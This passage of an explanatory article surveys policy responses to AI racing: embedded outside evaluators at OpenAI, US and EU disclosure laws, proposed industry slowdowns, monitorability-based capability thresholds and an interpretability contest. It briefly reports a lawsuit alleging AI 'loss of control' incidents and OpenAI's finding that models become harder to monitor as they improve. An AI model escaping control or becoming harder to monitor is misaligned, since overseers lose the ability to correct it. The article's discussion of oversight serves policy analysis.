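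| Goodfire | Models' internal computation during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Goodfire's work is mainly about how models produce their behaviour. It could improve OpenAI's understanding, but it gives the public less of a check on the company, because OpenAI is the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

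Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. These limits matter for understanding as well as oversight, because employees can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

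Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo negotiated a useful protection that lets it say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

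The race causes part of the difficulty. According to The Straits Times, companies restrict what evaluators see because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators could partly solve this problem by agreeing to wait a long time before working for another laboratory, though few experts may be willing.

### What the laws require

Governments can require disclosure from companies that would prefer not to volunteer it. The table shows three laws that apply to frontier developers.

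| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep technical documents | Applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

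None of these laws requires a developer to explain how its model works. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to document their main design choices and the reasons for them, but a developer can explain why it chose a transformer without knowing how the trained network reaches an answer. The EU's voluntary code of practice mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard. OpenAI's summary of the framework it wrote to meet the Californian and European requirements lists risk assessment, model reporting, security, incident response and outside expertise, but not interpretability (OpenAI, 2026).

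Illinois's SB 315 combines disclosure with audits. Audits can discourage a company from ignoring its own promises during a race. But an audit that checks whether a company followed its safety plan would protect understanding only if the plan called for it.

Regulators could ask developers to predict how a model will behave in conditions they haven't tested, then have someone else run the tests. Developers who understand their models should predict more accurately than those who have only watched them pass familiar tests. This might work better than a law requiring developers to explain their models, which would be hard to enforce. No frontier developer could explain its model completely, so a strict law would amount to a ban, and developers might respond to a looser one with confident explanations that no regulator could check.

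Lawsuits can also make it more expensive for companies to rush. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the case doesn't yet show what a court would require. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may also discourage them from studying a fault if a court could later treat their findings as proof that they knew about it.

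### Slowing everybody down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so several proposals would slow the whole industry. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many laboratory employees shared the concern. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Two of his principles deal directly with pace. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, and the government could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safeguards had also improved. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait, of only 14 days, on its own.

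The difference makes sense for a company with rivals. In the earlier illustration of a race, waiting 14 days adds about a 4% chance of losing and waiting 90 days adds about 22%. If the law made every company wait 90 days, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, though possibly for other reasons.

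A six-week delay by itself would do little to close the understanding gap. In the example at the start, the racers learned to explain 20 kinds of task a year and ended with a gap of 290. At that rate, they would learn to explain about two more during a six-week pause in adding capabilities. A delay helps more if it leads to a specific discovery, as OpenAI's 11-day pause did, or if the company moves people onto the work. Anthropic says dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. These moves might matter more than the delay, although much of this work is about controlling models rather than explaining them.

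A computing professor at the National University of Singapore similarly told CNA that a company that slows its releases without putting more resources into understanding and control has only become slower.

### A threshold based on monitorability

OpenAI's proposal ties progress more closely than Amodei's to how well people can monitor AI systems. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model crossed each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for the first limit to focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. This would reward companies for keeping models easy to monitor. If a looped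 transformer made a model cheaper but harder to monitor, its developer might not be allowed to cross the first limit.

The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One possible reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8. Both give the whole word the same probability, since 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, but the perplexity per token is 64 for the first model and 8 for the second.

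Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company could therefore cheat fairly easily.

### Checking rivals at home and abroad

Computing power is easier to check than perplexity, because data centres and advanced chips are hard to hide. But it is an imperfect measure of capability. The studies of looped transformers that Kahn cited suggest that one design can sometimes match another while using half the computing power or less. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would have to account for such improvements, or companies could get around it by becoming more efficient.

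Voluntary agreements also have little force. Leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and ITPro reports that OpenAI connects its embedded assessments to the accord's requirement for independent assessment of safety controls. Amodei welcomed the accord, but argued that a single company would put the public at risk if it abandoned its voluntary commitments. OpenAI similarly complains that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

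Foreign rivals are the hardest to include. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every new American model by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The delay may be shorter, because developers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by blocking chip exports to China and its remote access to data centres. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge leaks quickly and a lead is hard to keep, export controls will achieve less than he hopes, but the US will also lose less by slowing down.

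A slowdown would also delay useful products, such as medicines. Suppose a new system would be worth $100 billion a year to the public, so that a three-month delay would cost $25 billion. If the feared disaster would cost $5 trillion, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures, but it matters whether people use the extra time to learn something, because the delay costs the same either way.

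Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Others think his proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would prevent the largest possible gap in understanding by stopping those systems from being built, but governments would still have to define them and detect anyone building one in secret.

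### Racing to explain

Competition could also reward explanation. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which NeurIPS (2026) accepted as a conference contest, builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, where teams compete to build models that solve difficult problems. In the new contest, teams receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and try to predict whether the model will still solve it after the change.

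One problem in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the distance from one corner to another point that the problem defines. The organisers have written the solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. A model that has found a general method should still answer correctly, while one that has memorised the original or relies on a shortcut may fail. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that such changes can mislead even frontier models.

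This contest comes unusually close to testing scientific understanding, because teams have to predict model behaviour in conditions they haven't seen. But it scores only accuracy. Teams may use a model's internal states, but they may also use token probabilities or other statistics that require no knowledge of the mechanism, so a team could win by noticing that models tend to fail when they sound uncertain.

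The organisers' early tests suggest that this could happen. They tried two simple methods on one small model, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 58% |
| Classifier that uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons | 69% |

The confidence method did better, though the scores varied so much between parts of the data that the difference may be luck. The final test will also be fairly small. Its roughly 240 cases come from only 30 problems, each combined with at least eight models, so a small difference between two entries will be weak evidence that one is better.

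The incentives are modest as well. Štefánik and colleagues hoped a sponsor would provide $500 for the best method in each of two tracks. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* puts the prizes for the main olympiad at $2.2 million. The organisers expected 20 to 40 good entries, while more than 4,000 teams entered the main contest. But the organisers also offer free access to powerful computers and to the models, which many researchers need more than prize money. The main olympiad now requires winning teams to report how they trained their models, so some of the effort that goes into winning should produce knowledge that others can use.

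A contest could reward teams more directly for understanding mechanisms by asking them to identify the part of a network responsible for a failure, then checking whether changing that part fixes the failure. Gao and colleagues' work on sparse models shows that researchers can do this for simple tasks. It would be much harder for models that solve olympiad problems.

### How the measures rank

The table orders the measures by how good the evidence is that they work as intended, not by how much good they might do.

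| Measure | Best evidence | Where people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping graders away from the chain of thought | Training experiment | AI, at one company |
| Funding groups that don't compete for priority | Comparison of protein structures | Academic science only |
| Registered reports | Comparisons of published papers | Academic science only |
| Embedded evaluators | Flaws and facts that short reviews uncovered | AI, at two companies |
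| Safety cases | Long use with a mixed record | Mainly other industries |
| Scoop protection | Models, and surveys of what scientists fear | No direct test |
| Disclosure laws, an industry-wide slowdown and interpretability contests | Too new to judge, or not yet tried | No direct test |

Which measure should rank first is debatable, because the chain-of-thought experiment tested a narrow rule under controlled conditions, while the comparison of protein structures dealt with racing itself. Registered reports rank slightly lower because their authors chose the format. An industry-wide slowdown could have a larger effect than any measure ranked above it, but nobody has tried one.

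Scoop protection would be the easiest of these to test properly. A publisher could tell a randomly chosen half of the structural biologists starting new projects that it will consider their papers even if a rival publishes first. The Protein Data Bank would later show whether those scientists worked longer and produced better structures than the rest.
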